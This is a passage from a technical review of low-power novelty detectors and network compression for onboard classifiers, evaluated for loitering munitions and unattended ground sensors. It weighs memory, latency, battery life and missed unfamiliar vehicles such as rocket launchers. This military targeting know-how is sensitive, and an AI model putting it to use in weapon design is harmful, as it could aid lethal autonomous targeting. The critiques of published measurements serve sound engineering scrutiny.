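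The microcontrollers found in the Geran-3 have no known link to a neural network, so one can only infer which military systems would run a novelty detector on such a chip. The most plausible uses are unattended ground sensors, which might listen for vehicles for weeks on a battery, and munitions too small or cheap for a Jetson. Two lithium AA cells hold about 9 watt-hours, enough to run a 7-watt Jetson for 77 minutes or a 25-milliwatt microcontroller for 15 days.

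Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, tested their design on two boards that span this class.

| Board | Flash | Working memory | Clock speed | Typical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (STM32F767ZI) | 2 MB | 512 KB | 216 MHz | 285 mW |
| Small (STM32L432KC) | 256 KB | 64 KB | 80 MHz | 25 mW |

### QUTE and the ensembles that did not fit

QUTE is a smaller form of early-exit ensemble. In an ordinary early-exit ensemble, engineers attach extra classifiers partway through a network and average their predictions with the final one, so a single forward pass produces several predictions. The early classifiers are less accurate because they have only simple features to work with. In a small ResNet with three stages, classifiers after the first and second stages labelled 60% and 71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84% for the final classifier. Engineers can make up the difference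 by giving the early exits larger layers, but these add 397,000 parameters, while QUTE adds 8,200.

QUTE puts its extra heads, each made of one light convolutional layer and a classifier, at the end of the network, where the features are best. To stop the heads from learning the same predictions, engineers attach temporary early exits at different depths and pair each with a head. Before every batch of training images, the software copies each early exit's convolutional weights into its paired head. The head trains on that batch, and then the next copy overwrites those weights. This forces the rest of the network to work with heads that respond to the features in different ways.

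For the last tenth of training, engineers freeze the main network and continue training the heads. They then delete the early exits and the network's original output, which tends to be overconfident. The deployed network averages the predictions of the remaining heads. When Ghanathe and Wilton trained the same design without copying weights, its ability to detect drops in accuracy fell by 15% on average.

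The tests compared QUTE with an early-exit ensemble and a deep ensemble of two networks. The table gives the flash memory and time each method needed for a network that recognises ten spoken words and for ResNet-8, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Speech, small board | CIFAR-10, small board | CIFAR-10, large board |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 85 KB, 161 ms | 188 KB, 291 ms | 344 KB, 58 ms |
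| Deep ensemble of two | 111 KB, 321 ms | did not fit | 423 KB, 116 ms |
| Early-exit ensemble | 158 KB, 376 ms | did not fit | 736 KB, 65 ms |
| QUTE | 93 KB, 173 ms | 201 KB, 298 ms | 355 KB, 60 ms |

On the small board, the early-exit ensemble for CIFAR-10 was 270 KB too large, so minor adjustments would not have made it fit. The deep ensemble was 1.9 KB too large, which is less than 1% of the board's flash, and engineers could probably make it fit by trimming the network slightly. It would still take twice as long to run as one network. A deep ensemble of five networks would not fit, because each extra copy of ResNet-8 added 79 KB on the large board.

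On the large board, the deep ensemble was more accurate, which the memory figures don't reflect. It classified 88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for QUTE and 83% for a single network.

These measurements agree with simple calculations. At one byte per parameter, QUTE's heads should add about 8 KB and the early-exit ensemble's layers about 397 KB, and the measured increases on the large board were 11 KB and 391 KB. On both boards, two networks took twice as long to run as one. But parameter counts can be a poor guide to total memory. In a network for handwritten digits, the program code took up four times as much memory as the weights.

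Ghanathe and Wilton give typical power but not energy per prediction, which can be estimated by multiplying that power by their timings. Analysing one speech clip on the small board takes about 4.0 millijoules with a single network, 4.3 with QUTE and 8.0 with the deep ensemble. A ground sensor that analysed one clip a second would run on the two AA cells for about 93 days with the single network, 87 with QUTE and 47 with the deep ensemble. The microphone and the chip's power draw between clips would shorten all three times.

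The small board looks less suitable for a munition that has to recognise objects. It takes 298 milliseconds to process an image only 32 pixels wide, and a munition flying at 100 metres a second would travel about 30 metres in that time. QUTE accounts for 7 of those milliseconds, so the classifier causes most of the delay.

### SNAP-UQ and the surprise between layers

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, score how predictably one layer of a network leads to the next. They monitor, or tap, two layers, one near the middle of the network and one near the end. For each, the software compresses the previous layer's output into a short list of numbers, usually 32 to 128. Two small 8-bit heads use this list to predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel in the tapped layer. The surprise is the average squared error, measured in standard deviations:

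surprise = average over channels of [(a − μ) / σ]²

Here, a is the channel's actual value. If the heads predict a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an actual value of 2.5 contributes 1 to the average, and a value of 4 contributes 16. Familiar inputs should average about 1 if the heads predict the spread correctly. The novelty score is a weighted average of the surprise at the two layers.

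The heads learn from familiar data without labels, either alongside the classifier or afterwards. Engineers then usually fit a curve that converts the surprise and the classifier's confidence into a probability of error. Fitting the curve requires labelled examples of both familiar inputs and degraded or novel ones. Designers who lack these examples could instead set a threshold on the surprise using only familiar data. In a test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the detection score only from 0.70 to 0.69.

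A Mahalanobis detector checks whether a layer's features are unusual on their own, while SNAP-UQ checks whether they are unusual given the preceding layer's features. SNAP-UQ could therefore flag a rocket launcher whose features fall within the normal range at each layer but do not normally occur together. It would still miss the launcher if feature collapse made those features match a familiar object's.

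SNAP-UQ appears to cost less than nothing. The table shows some of the published measurements.

| Board and task | Method | Flash | Working memory | Latency | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, speech | One network | 220 KB | 84 KB | 60 ms | 2.1 mJ |
| Large, speech | Deep ensemble | 290 KB | 108 KB | 70 ms | 2.5 mJ |
| Large, speech | Early-exit ensemble | 360 KB | 132 KB | 85 ms | 3.0 mJ |
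| Large, speech | SNAP-UQ | 182 KB | 70 KB | 52 ms | 1.7 mJ |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | One network | 180 KB | 92 KB | 260 ms | 9.5 mJ |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | SNAP-UQ | 158 KB | 85 KB | 178 ms | 6.4 mJ |

Both ensembles again failed to fit on the small board for CIFAR-10.

### Why SNAP-UQ's measurements are doubtful

Adding a detector to a network cannot by itself make the network smaller and faster. Lamaakal and colleagues list 28 KB of extra weights for the usual version of SNAP-UQ, so the 220 KB speech network should have grown to about 248 KB instead of shrinking to 182 KB. They most likely compiled the two programs differently. In a note to their results, they describe the SNAP-UQ version as using 8-bit numbers and fused operations, which combine several steps into one, and the plain version as having an extra entropy calculation and a buffer. However, they state elsewhere that every method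 used the same number format.

The SNAP-UQ paper attributes the method's speed to a final stage that needs less computation, and describes the main layers' running time as identical for all methods. But the percentages in its breakdown of running time imply that, for speech on the small board, the main layers took about 138 milliseconds in the plain network and 97 with SNAP-UQ.

The ensemble timings are just as hard to explain. Lamaakal and colleagues describe deep ensembles of three to five networks, yet these took only 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as one network. In QUTE's tests, two networks took twice as long as one. This suggests that the SNAP-UQ timings did not come from running complete ensembles. If so, they make ensembles look too fast and understate the detector's advantage over them.

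Other figures in the paper conflict with the hardware or with each other. The small chip has 64 KB of working memory, but the paper reports that the CIFAR-10 programs used 85 and 92 KB on it. Dividing the reported energy by latency gives 33 to 42 mW on both boards, whereas Ghanathe and Wilton list 285 mW for the large board and 25 mW for the small one. An appendix describes a 600 MHz processor but repeats the main results' timings for both boards, which run at 216 and 80 MHz. One version of SNAP-UQ takes 88 ms in one table and 79 ms in another.

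SNAP-UQ could still work on the small board. If it added 28 KB to the ResNet-8 program that Ghanathe and Wilton measured, the total would be about 216 KB, which fits in the board's flash. It adds less than 2% to the arithmetic, so the running time should be close to 300 milliseconds. These estimates are a safer basis for planning than the published savings. The group has released its code, so other engineers can repeat the measurements.

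### TCUQ and its moving threshold

*TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025), the same group's other design, checks for instability over time. It keeps a record of the last 16 images or 20 sound clips and compares the network's output for each new input with its output one, two and four inputs earlier. It measures how much the class percentages and the features have changed, and how often the predicted label differs. A fourth signal is low confidence in the current prediction.

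A small formula, fitted in advance on labelled examples, combines the four signals into an uncertainty score U between 0 and 1. The software then calculates:

S(x) = 0.7 × U + 0.3 × (1 − highest confidence)

The software withholds the prediction when S(x) exceeds a threshold that changes during operation. By default, it tries to keep the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores so far. A separate limit caps withheld predictions at 15% over the long run.

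The record of 16 images takes up only 672 bytes, with 32 feature values and ten class percentages per image stored as single bytes. For CIFAR-10 on the large board, TCUQ raised working memory from 78.5 to 81 KB and latency from 58.3 to 59.5 milliseconds.

The moving threshold is a more serious problem for a weapon or sensor. Suppose a sensor records 1,000 familiar sounds and then only novel ones, all with higher scores. After about 111 novel sounds, they make up 10% of the total, and the threshold begins to rise into their range, so the software accepts more and more of them as familiar. A fixed threshold set on familiar data would keep flagging them. The moving threshold also causes false alarms, because about 10% of familiar inputs exceed it by design.

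TCUQ can also miss a launcher that the network confidently labels "truck" in every frame, because all four signals then indicate a reliable prediction. The network's output could look much less stable during a fast turn past several familiar vehicles.

The published tests used separate photographs and one-second sound clips, so they do not establish how often either error would occur. If ten equally common classes arrive in random order, the correct label changes from one input to the next nine times out of ten, even when every input is familiar, whereas in a video of one vehicle it should hardly change.

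Some of TCUQ's results also closely match QUTE's. Both designs needed 93 KB for speech on the small board, and 201 KB and 298 milliseconds for CIFAR-10, even though QUTE adds output heads and TCUQ adds a record of past inputs. In a test on a larger image collection, Lamaakal and colleagues removed the temporary exits that TCUQ uses only in training. The F1 score fell from 0.380 to 0.350, and a measure of prediction error rose from 3.813 to 4.743. Ghanathe and Wilton had already published the same four numbers, with the same error margins, for removing QUTE's weight copying. TCUQ's figures therefore cannot count as independent evidence without new measurements.

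The group's two papers also give different latencies for the plain speech network on the large board, 22.9 milliseconds in TCUQ's tests and 60 milliseconds in SNAP-UQ's. The TCUQ paper reports 43% lower latency than an early-exit ensemble for speech on that board in one passage, and 27% lower for the board as a whole in another.

### How well the three designs detect novelty

The next table gives the published AUROC for separating novel inputs from familiar ones that the network classified correctly. Excluding misclassified familiar inputs makes the task easier.

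| Method | Digits, then clothing | Known words, then other sounds | CIFAR-10, then house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| QUTE | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| TCUQ | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| SNAP-UQ | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Both image tests are far-OOD. The speech test is closer to the problem of an unfamiliar vehicle, because most of its novel inputs are other spoken words. On that test, the best design improves AUROC by only 0.02 over a single network's ordinary confidence score, and even that comparison is uncertain. For each of the seven methods, QUTE reports the same AUROC for detecting unfamiliar words as for detecting mistakes on familiar and corrupted words. These are different tests, so one column may be a copying error.

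The rankings of SNAP-UQ and TCUQ are even weaker evidence. Their papers give exactly the same scores for the older methods as Ghanathe and Wilton's QUTE paper. But Lamaakal and colleagues list 99% accuracy for their digit classifier, while QUTE's plain digit classifier was about 91% accurate. If they took the older scores from QUTE's tests, part of SNAP-UQ's lead may come from using a better classifier. They also give two different values, 0.86 and 0.94, for SNAP-UQ on digits and clothing.

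All three designs mainly target corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or noisy sound. The tests measure how well a detector recognises that the network's accuracy over the last 100 predictions has fallen far below normal. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1 and is high if the detector catches most drops with few false alarms. On corrupted speech, a single network scored 0.52, QUTE 0.61, TCUQ 0.63 and SNAP-UQ 0.65.

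SNAP-UQ took a median of 41 clips to detect the drops in speech accuracy that it caught, compared with 67 for one network. At one clip a second, that is a delay of 41 seconds, which is probably acceptable for a ground sensor. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the median was 27 frames, or about 8 seconds at the speed QUTE measured on the small board. A small munition might complete its flight in that time. The true delay is longer, because the count starts only once the average accuracy over 100 predictions has fallen.

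A much simpler detector may work as well as SNAP-UQ on novel objects. Lamaakal and colleagues tested a reduced form of Mahalanobis distance that stores each class's average features and each channel's variance, but not the full covariance matrix. They estimate that it needs about 5 KB for CIFAR-10 and usually takes less than 2 milliseconds. It took 36 frames to detect corruption, compared with 27 for SNAP-UQ, but its AUROC on house numbers was 0.95, compared with 0.94. A designer with a few kilobytes to spare would have good reason to try it first.

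## Experiments with compressed networks and detectors

Onboard computers usually run compressed networks, which need less memory, time and energy. Compression can change the scores a novelty detector uses even when the classifier's accuracy stays almost the same. In published tests, novelty detection improved slightly, worsened or collapsed, depending largely on how engineers compressed the network. A threshold set on the original network can be wrong for the compressed one, even when the detector still ranks inputs well.

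### How engineers shrink a network

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, commonly 8 instead of 32. Engineers choose a range from a to b that covers a layer's values and divide it into 255 equal steps:

scale = (b − a) / 255

zero point = −a / scale, rounded

stored integer = (x / scale, rounded) + zero point

recovered value = scale × (stored integer − zero point)

If the range is −2 to 8.2, the scale is 0.04 and the zero point is 50. The software divides 3.17 by 0.04, rounds the result to 79 and adds 50 to get 129, which it later converts back to 0.04 × 79 = 3.16. It sets values outside the range to the nearest end, so 12 becomes 8.2.

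In post-training quantization, engineers typically find the range of activation values to represent by running familiar images through the finished network. A novel image can produce values outside that range, and clipping them removes part of what made the image look unusual. That could hurt a detector that measures distances between features, but it could help the energy score, much as ReAct's deliberate clipping does. Quantization-aware training imitates the rounding during training so the weights can adapt to it.

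Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero or removes whole filters. Zeroing scattered weights saves storage but often no time, because most chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Removing whole filters saves both. Distillation can train one student network to imitate either an ensemble or a single large network.

Layers differ in how much compression they tolerate. Klein notes that engineers often treat them all alike, and describes a tool called Galen that sets each layer's compression according to its sensitivity and its measured speed on the chip. Galen is designed to preserve accuracy, which is not the same as preserving novelty scores.

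### Why accuracy holds while scores move

A classifier's label depends only on which logit is highest. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) shows that quantization cannot change the label if the highest logit leads the next by at least twice the largest rounding error in any logit. An image of a truck with logits of 8, 1 and 0 has a lead of 7, so it keeps its label unless some logit moves by more than 3.5. The energy score has no such margin, so any error in the top logit changes the score by almost the same amount.

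Errors that shift every logit by the same amount are the hardest to notice. If quantization lowers every logit by 0.5, the label and the softmax percentages stay the same, but the energy score and the maximum-logit score both rise by 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues found that storing weights in 4 bits changed the label for only 3–6% of inputs when they used networks as classifiers, but changed the top result for 33–46% of queries when they used them to find the most similar stored item. A nearest-neighbour detector also searches stored features, but it uses only the distance to a neighbour, not the neighbour's identity, so it should suffer less than these figures suggest. Detectors that combine several high logits may be more vulnerable, because even in classifiers that kept their accuracy, the same five classes kept the highest scores for only 28–47% of inputs. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization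 Work?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where 4-bit weights tend to preserve the top-ranked outputs while probabilities change.

Mahalanobis distance is especially sensitive to rounding errors in directions where familiar features vary little, because it divides by their variance. If rounding errors are spread evenly within each step, as *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) assumes for weights, steps of 0.04 add an error variance of 0.04² / 12, or about 0.00013. A direction in which familiar features have a standard deviation of only 0.01 (a variance of 0.0001) adds an average of 1 to a familiar image's squared distance in the 32-bit network, but 2.3 with rounded features and the old covariance matrix. If many directions behave like this, ordinary trucks look novel. Recalculating the matrix from the rounded features brings the average back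 to 1, but the rounding noise can still hide a small difference that would have revealed a launcher.

### A threshold that misfires

Suppose the energy scores of familiar frames are normally distributed with a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of novel frames have a mean of −5 and the same standard deviation. Engineers set the threshold at −6.36 on the 32-bit network, so that 95% of familiar frames pass, then deploy an 8-bit version whose scores all differ from the original's by the same half a point.

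| Version | Familiar frames flagged | Novel frames accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5% | 9% | 0.98 |
| 8-bit, scores 0.5 higher | 13% | 3% | 0.98 |
| 8-bit, scores 0.5 lower | 1.6% | 20% | 0.98 |
| 8-bit, threshold reset | 5% | 9% | 0.98 |

At 30 frames a second, the upward shift increases false flags from 1.5 to about 4 a second. The downward shift is more dangerous, because the detector raises fewer flags and seems to work well while it misses twice as many novel vehicles.

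AUROC cannot reveal either fault because it doesn't depend on a threshold. FPR95 can also miss them because testers normally set a new threshold for each network they measure. Engineers therefore have to run familiar images through the deployed version, recalculate the threshold and any stored statistics from the results, and test that version again, as they must after retraining.

A simulation of a compressed network may not closely match its output on the chip. In *EdgeZSAD*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a detector of manufacturing defects on Qualcomm chips and compared the output of its first block with that of the full-precision version. The error was 0.9% in a simulation on an ordinary processor but 3.5% on the chip. One set of values had inherited a range about six times too wide, and the chip appeared to convert those values from 16 bits to 8, which left only about 43 of the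 255 steps in use. Giving the values their own range cut the error to 1.3%.

In tests on 4,971 images, Cho and colleagues applied the correction throughout the network and recovered 90–98% of the detection performance lost to quantization. An unsuitable range could cause the same fault in a drone's detector, although scratches on metal parts are very different from unfamiliar vehicles.

### Compressed autoencoders

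Bansal and colleagues compressed two VAE detectors, using images from a small Duckietown robot whose computer is a Jetson Nano. Both detectors score only the latent code. The first detected unfamiliar brightness and had an AUROC of 0.852 before compression. Quantization shrank it from 67 MB to about 18 MB. The version with quantization-aware training had a higher AUROC than the original and took 57 milliseconds per image. The version with dynamic quantization, which recalculates the ranges of intermediate results for each image, took 90 milliseconds.

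Pruning was riskier. AUROC fell sharply after Bansal and colleagues had removed about 50% of the VAE, although its loss stayed about level until they had removed some 60%. A student network with 7 million parameters, down from 17 million, detected novelty better than one with 400,000, which lacked a convolutional layer.

The second detector looked for unfamiliar movement, and the novel images contained artificial rain and snow. Bansal and colleagues removed whole layers, then made a 16-bit floating-point version for the graphics processor and an 8-bit version for the ordinary processor cores. Running time fell by 20% on the graphics processor and 28% on the ordinary cores, with AUROC within 5% of the original. Removing layers sped up the 8-bit version the most, but its AUROC also fell much faster.

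Further pruning raised the second detector's scores for both familiar and novel images. AUROC changed little because both sets of scores rose together, but a threshold set before this pruning would have produced more false alarms. With about 90% of the weights removed, both sets of scores fell sharply. A detector with a fixed threshold could then accept nearly everything without any sign of a fault.

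Feng and colleagues had earlier converted a movement-based VAE to 8 bits after training, to run on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with an Edge TPU, Google's plug-in accelerator. One check took 58 milliseconds instead of 149, and memory fell from 8.7 to 2.4 MB. Calculating the movement between frames still took 32 milliseconds, because that step ran on the Raspberry Pi itself.

The converted detector remained usable but lost more performance than classifiers usually do. Feng and colleagues cite an image classifier whose accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 79.5%. They suggest that the detector's loss may come from converting the integer outputs back to ordinary numbers to calculate the score, a step that a classifier can skip. The formula for the latent score contains the logarithm of a variance, which is sensitive to rounding when the variance is small. If variances are stored in steps of 0.01, rounding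 a variance of 0.014 to 0.01 adds 0.17 to the score. A designer could avoid this by keeping the last layer in floating point, which would add little computing time.

Compression can also slow a detector down. When Feng and colleagues converted another VAE, its running time rose from 347 to 492 milliseconds because most of its decoder could not run on the Edge TPU and the intermediate results had to travel back over a USB cable.

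The two studies reached different conclusions about whether an 8-bit VAE detects novelty as well as the original. The training method is a likely reason, since Bansal and colleagues trained their best version with rounding and Feng and colleagues trained theirs without it. The networks and images also differed. Both studies mainly concern weather, light and movement, so they give little evidence about unfamiliar types of vehicle.

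### Novelty scores from quantized classifiers

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*. They used 16 quantization methods to reduce the weights of ten vision-language models to 8, 6 or 4 bits. These models classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. They then tested how well six novelty scores, including softmax confidence and energy, separated familiar image collections from novel ones.

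Novelty detection closely followed classification accuracy. Some 8-bit models had a slightly higher AUROC than their originals, while badly quantized models lost both accuracy and the ability to detect novelty. Quantizing by simple rounding after training lowered accuracy by more than 5% in 62% of tests, compared with 5.6% of tests for a method that first rotates the values so that a few extreme ones don't stretch the range.

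Scores also moved in the successful cases. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the gap between the average familiar and novel scores grew from 1.08 to 1.43. The wider gap makes the two sets easier to separate, but at least one of them has moved relative to the old threshold.

Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the improvements to a filtering effect. Rounding masks the directions in which features vary least, so the network relies more on broad shapes and less on fine texture. This may help it reject images that share only texture with a known class, but it could make it harder to reject a launcher that differs from a known truck only in a small detail behind the cab. The tests also used simulated quantization and left out Mahalanobis distance, the score most sensitive to small variations.

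Results for corrupted images conflict. Bouguerra and colleagues found that successful 8-bit quantization made classification more robust to noise, blur and similar corruption, by a relative 8.9% on average. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) found the reverse with 4-bit weights. DeiT-S, a small image classifier, lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy on clean photographs, but about 4 points on noisy photographs and 5.6 points on those with altered contrast.

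One likely reason is the number of bits, since a 4-bit step is 17 times as wide as an 8-bit step over the same range, though 4-bit methods often reduce this problem by giving each small group of weights its own scale. The 8.9% figure also covers only models that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on unshifted images. *Recti-Q* used the most severe level of corruption, while Bouguerra and colleagues used a middle one.

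ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points on noisy photographs, which seems to contradict the *Recti-Q* result but is weak evidence of how well such networks tolerate 4 bits. The tool probably left most of ResNet-50's weights unquantized, since the file shrank by just 7%, from 98 to 91 MB, while DeiT-S shrank by 69%.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 lost points by training a correction to the logits. The correction can take up as little as 6 KB. A developer could send one to drones already in service, but each update would change the logits and so require a new novelty threshold.

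Evidence on repeated passes through quantized networks is much weaker. Singhal and Srinivasan (2024), in *Extracting Usable Predictions from Quantized Networks through Uncertainty Quantification for OOD Detection*, used Monte Carlo dropout with two 8-bit classifiers. Quantization cut their size by a factor of four and reduced accuracy from 73% to 72% in one and 71% in the other. The first classifier rejected 23 of 100 test images as uncertain, 15 of which it had misclassified. The second rejected 19, 15 of which it had misclassified.

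These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and the tests on corrupted images used only 20 images per type. The published results for one network under severe corruption are also identical to those for the other under mild corruption, which looks like a copying error.

### Pruning that helps and pruning that harms

Removing the right weights from a network can improve novelty detection. *Average of Pruning* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) argues that an oversized network learns many weak features that familiar and novel images share. These features slightly improve classification but make novel images look familiar.

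The lottery-ticket method trains a network, removes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their values from early in training, and trains again. Nine rounds leave about 13% of the weights. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.916 to 0.929 and lowered the FPR95 from 50% to 46%. Also averaging the weights from late in training improved detection further. With the maximum logit as the score instead of softmax confidence, pruning and averaging together lowered the FPR95 from 35% to 26%.

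On the same network, removing weights at random made detection worse, and continuing to train the surviving weights without resetting them did not work as well as the lottery-ticket method. Detection improved as the network became sparser, but declined past a certain point. On ImageNet, where Cheng and colleagues pruned 80% of the weights in one step, most of the gains were small.

Their work also gives a reason to distrust small differences in other compression studies. Late in training, AUROC varied sharply from one saved version of a network to the next, while accuracy stayed steady. If a compressed detector beats its original by a point or two, some of that lead may therefore come from when training stopped.

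*Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) prunes purely to improve detection. It removes weights and neurons that affect the output either extremely strongly or hardly at all, and reports an FPR95 32.5% lower than the energy score's on ImageNet. *Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning* (Poyatos, Molina and colleagues, 2023) makes novelty detection a goal alongside accuracy and size, because heavy pruning can damage the activations that a detector uses. This approach suits a drone better than pruning for accuracy alone, but the designers would need novel examples to measure how well the pruned network detects novelty.

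Most of these savings would not make a drone's network faster, because the lottery-ticket method scatters zeros through the network and the drone's chip would need special support to skip them.

### Smaller networks and overconfidence

A designer can also start with a smaller network. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, trained a large YOLOv8 network and two small ones on driving scenes, then converted all three to 8-bit precision. One small network learned from the large one by distillation, and the other learned only from the labelled images. The conversion reduced the large network's mean average precision, a combined measure of how well it finds and labels objects, by 23%, compared with 5.6% and 5.8% for the small ones.

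The paper credits distillation with making the student robust to quantization, but the other small network had a nearly identical loss, which suggests that size mattered more. Distillation did make the student's detections more reliable. At 8 bits, 75% were correct, compared with 65% for the other small network and 55% for the large one. Fewer false detections would help a drone, but the test included no unfamiliar objects and ran on a desktop graphics card.

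Ghanathe and Wilton compared four sizes of ResNet on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images before designing QUTE.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage (smallest) | 72% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Two stages | 78% | 21% | 0.25 |
| Three stages | 87% | 27% | 0.25 |
| Four stages (largest) | 89% | 25% | 0.43 |

If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, the largest network was about 68% confident on corrupted images but right only 25% of the time, and the smallest was about 48% confident and right 20% of the time. The smallest was therefore less overconfident, but it was also less accurate on both clean and corrupted images. The three-stage network looks like the best choice of the four, since its accuracy on clean images is only 2 points lower than the largest network's and its calibration error is far lower.

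Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for novel images. As they widened a network, its accuracy kept rising, but its AUROC for detecting those images rose and then fell. Both results come from small photographs and a few network designs, so they don't establish which size is best for a drone. They are still a reason for designers to measure novelty detection at several sizes before compressing the most accurate network.

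## Comparisons of detection accuracy

A single-pass detector seems to be almost as reliable as an ensemble, provided that its score suits the network. In one near-OOD test on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five missed an estimated 360 of every 1,000 novel images, and the single-pass method DDU missed about 390. Two single-pass scores tested on similar images differed by more than ten times as much. Detection is much harder on larger and more varied collections. On near-OOD images from ImageNet, even the best low-compute scores miss roughly 700 of every 1,000.

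### Converting scores into missed vehicles

An FPR95 of 20% means that 200 of every 1,000 novel inputs go unflagged. By this measure, the energy score flagged 180 more novel images per 1,000 than softmax confidence did in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Benchmarks define FPR95 differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts familiar inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. Its larger successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts novel inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of novel ones.

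*RankOOD* (2025) lists error rates, apparently under the second definition, for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Softmax confidence has an error rate of 55% on near-OOD images and 35% on far-OOD images. A drone using this score to catch 95% of near-OOD vehicles would also flag more than half of familiar frames, or about 16 a second at 30 frames a second.

AUROC has only one definition, and it can give a rough estimate of the number of misses. Suppose the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, and d is the gap between their averages in standard deviations:

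d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

share of novel inputs missed = Φ(1.645 − d)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and a threshold of 1.645 lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. An AUROC of 0.76 gives a gap of 1.0, so the detector misses Φ(1.645 − 1.0) = Φ(0.645), or 74%, of novel inputs.

The estimate can be checked when the two spreads are equal, because both definitions of FPR95 then give the same number. For six detectors in *RankOOD*, the estimate is too high by up to 14 percentage points. The estimated misses below are therefore better for comparing detectors than for predicting how many vehicles a drone would miss.

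### Cheap scores on the same networks

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for the full 1,000-class ImageNet collection. The near-OOD images for ImageNet came from SSB-hard, which covers 980 other object categories, and NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-picked photographs. The far-OOD images included wildlife and surface textures.

The table gives the AUROC for nine scores that need one forward pass, and for ODIN, which takes about four times as long as the network alone. The last two columns are estimates from the formula above.

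| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Missed per 1,000, ImageNet near | Missed per 1,000, ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 | 740 | 570 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 | 730 | 450 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 | 740 | 450 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 | 800 | 430 |
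| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 | 790 | 340 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 | 720 | 300 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 | 710 | 220 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 | 930 | 770 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 | 730 | 540 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 | 760 | 450 |

The ranking of detection methods depends heavily on the images and the network. ASH ranks first in the table on ImageNet and last on CIFAR-10, where it misses an estimated 750 of every 1,000 near-OOD images, compared with 410 for the nearest-neighbour method. On ImageNet's near-OOD images, the nearest-neighbour method does worse than plain softmax confidence.

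Small changes to a calculation can affect accuracy more than the amount of computation does. Relative Mahalanobis distance takes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the image's distance to the average of all familiar images, regardless of class. This requires one more matrix and reduces the estimated misses on ImageNet's near-OOD images from 930 to 730. ODIN does worse than softmax confidence on both near-OOD tests despite its extra passes. A version of Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers scores 0.497 on ImageNet's near-OOD images, no better than guessing.

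Far-OOD results are a poor guide to how well a method will detect an unfamiliar vehicle. On ImageNet, switching from softmax confidence to ASH reduces estimated misses by 350 per 1,000 far-OOD images but by only 30 per 1,000 near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that improve far-OOD detection tend to improve near-OOD detection too, but by less.

Generative models did badly. The main comparison includes only one, OpenGAN, which learns to generate artificial features that stand in for novel images. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.537 for near-OOD images and 0.546 for far-OOD ones, and its far-OOD score varied widely between training runs. The comparison has no normalizing flow or diffusion model, but Javid and colleagues' results for their diffusion detector, DUO, can be roughly compared with it. DUO scored 0.657 when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and CIFAR-10 the novel one. With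 the same familiar set, softmax confidence averaged 0.803 over CIFAR-10 and one other near-OOD collection.

### Ensembles and dropout compared with cheap scores

Zhang and colleagues did not include deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout in their main comparison. Their abbreviation MCD refers to a network with two output branches, not Monte Carlo dropout. Accuracy comparisons for the two omitted methods therefore have to come from other studies.

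Mukhoti and colleagues' test of DDU is the closest like-for-like comparison. The published AUROCs, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the novel one, convert as follows.

| Method | AUROC | Estimated misses per 1,000 | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.894 | 450 | 1 |
| DDU | 0.913 | 390 | 1 |
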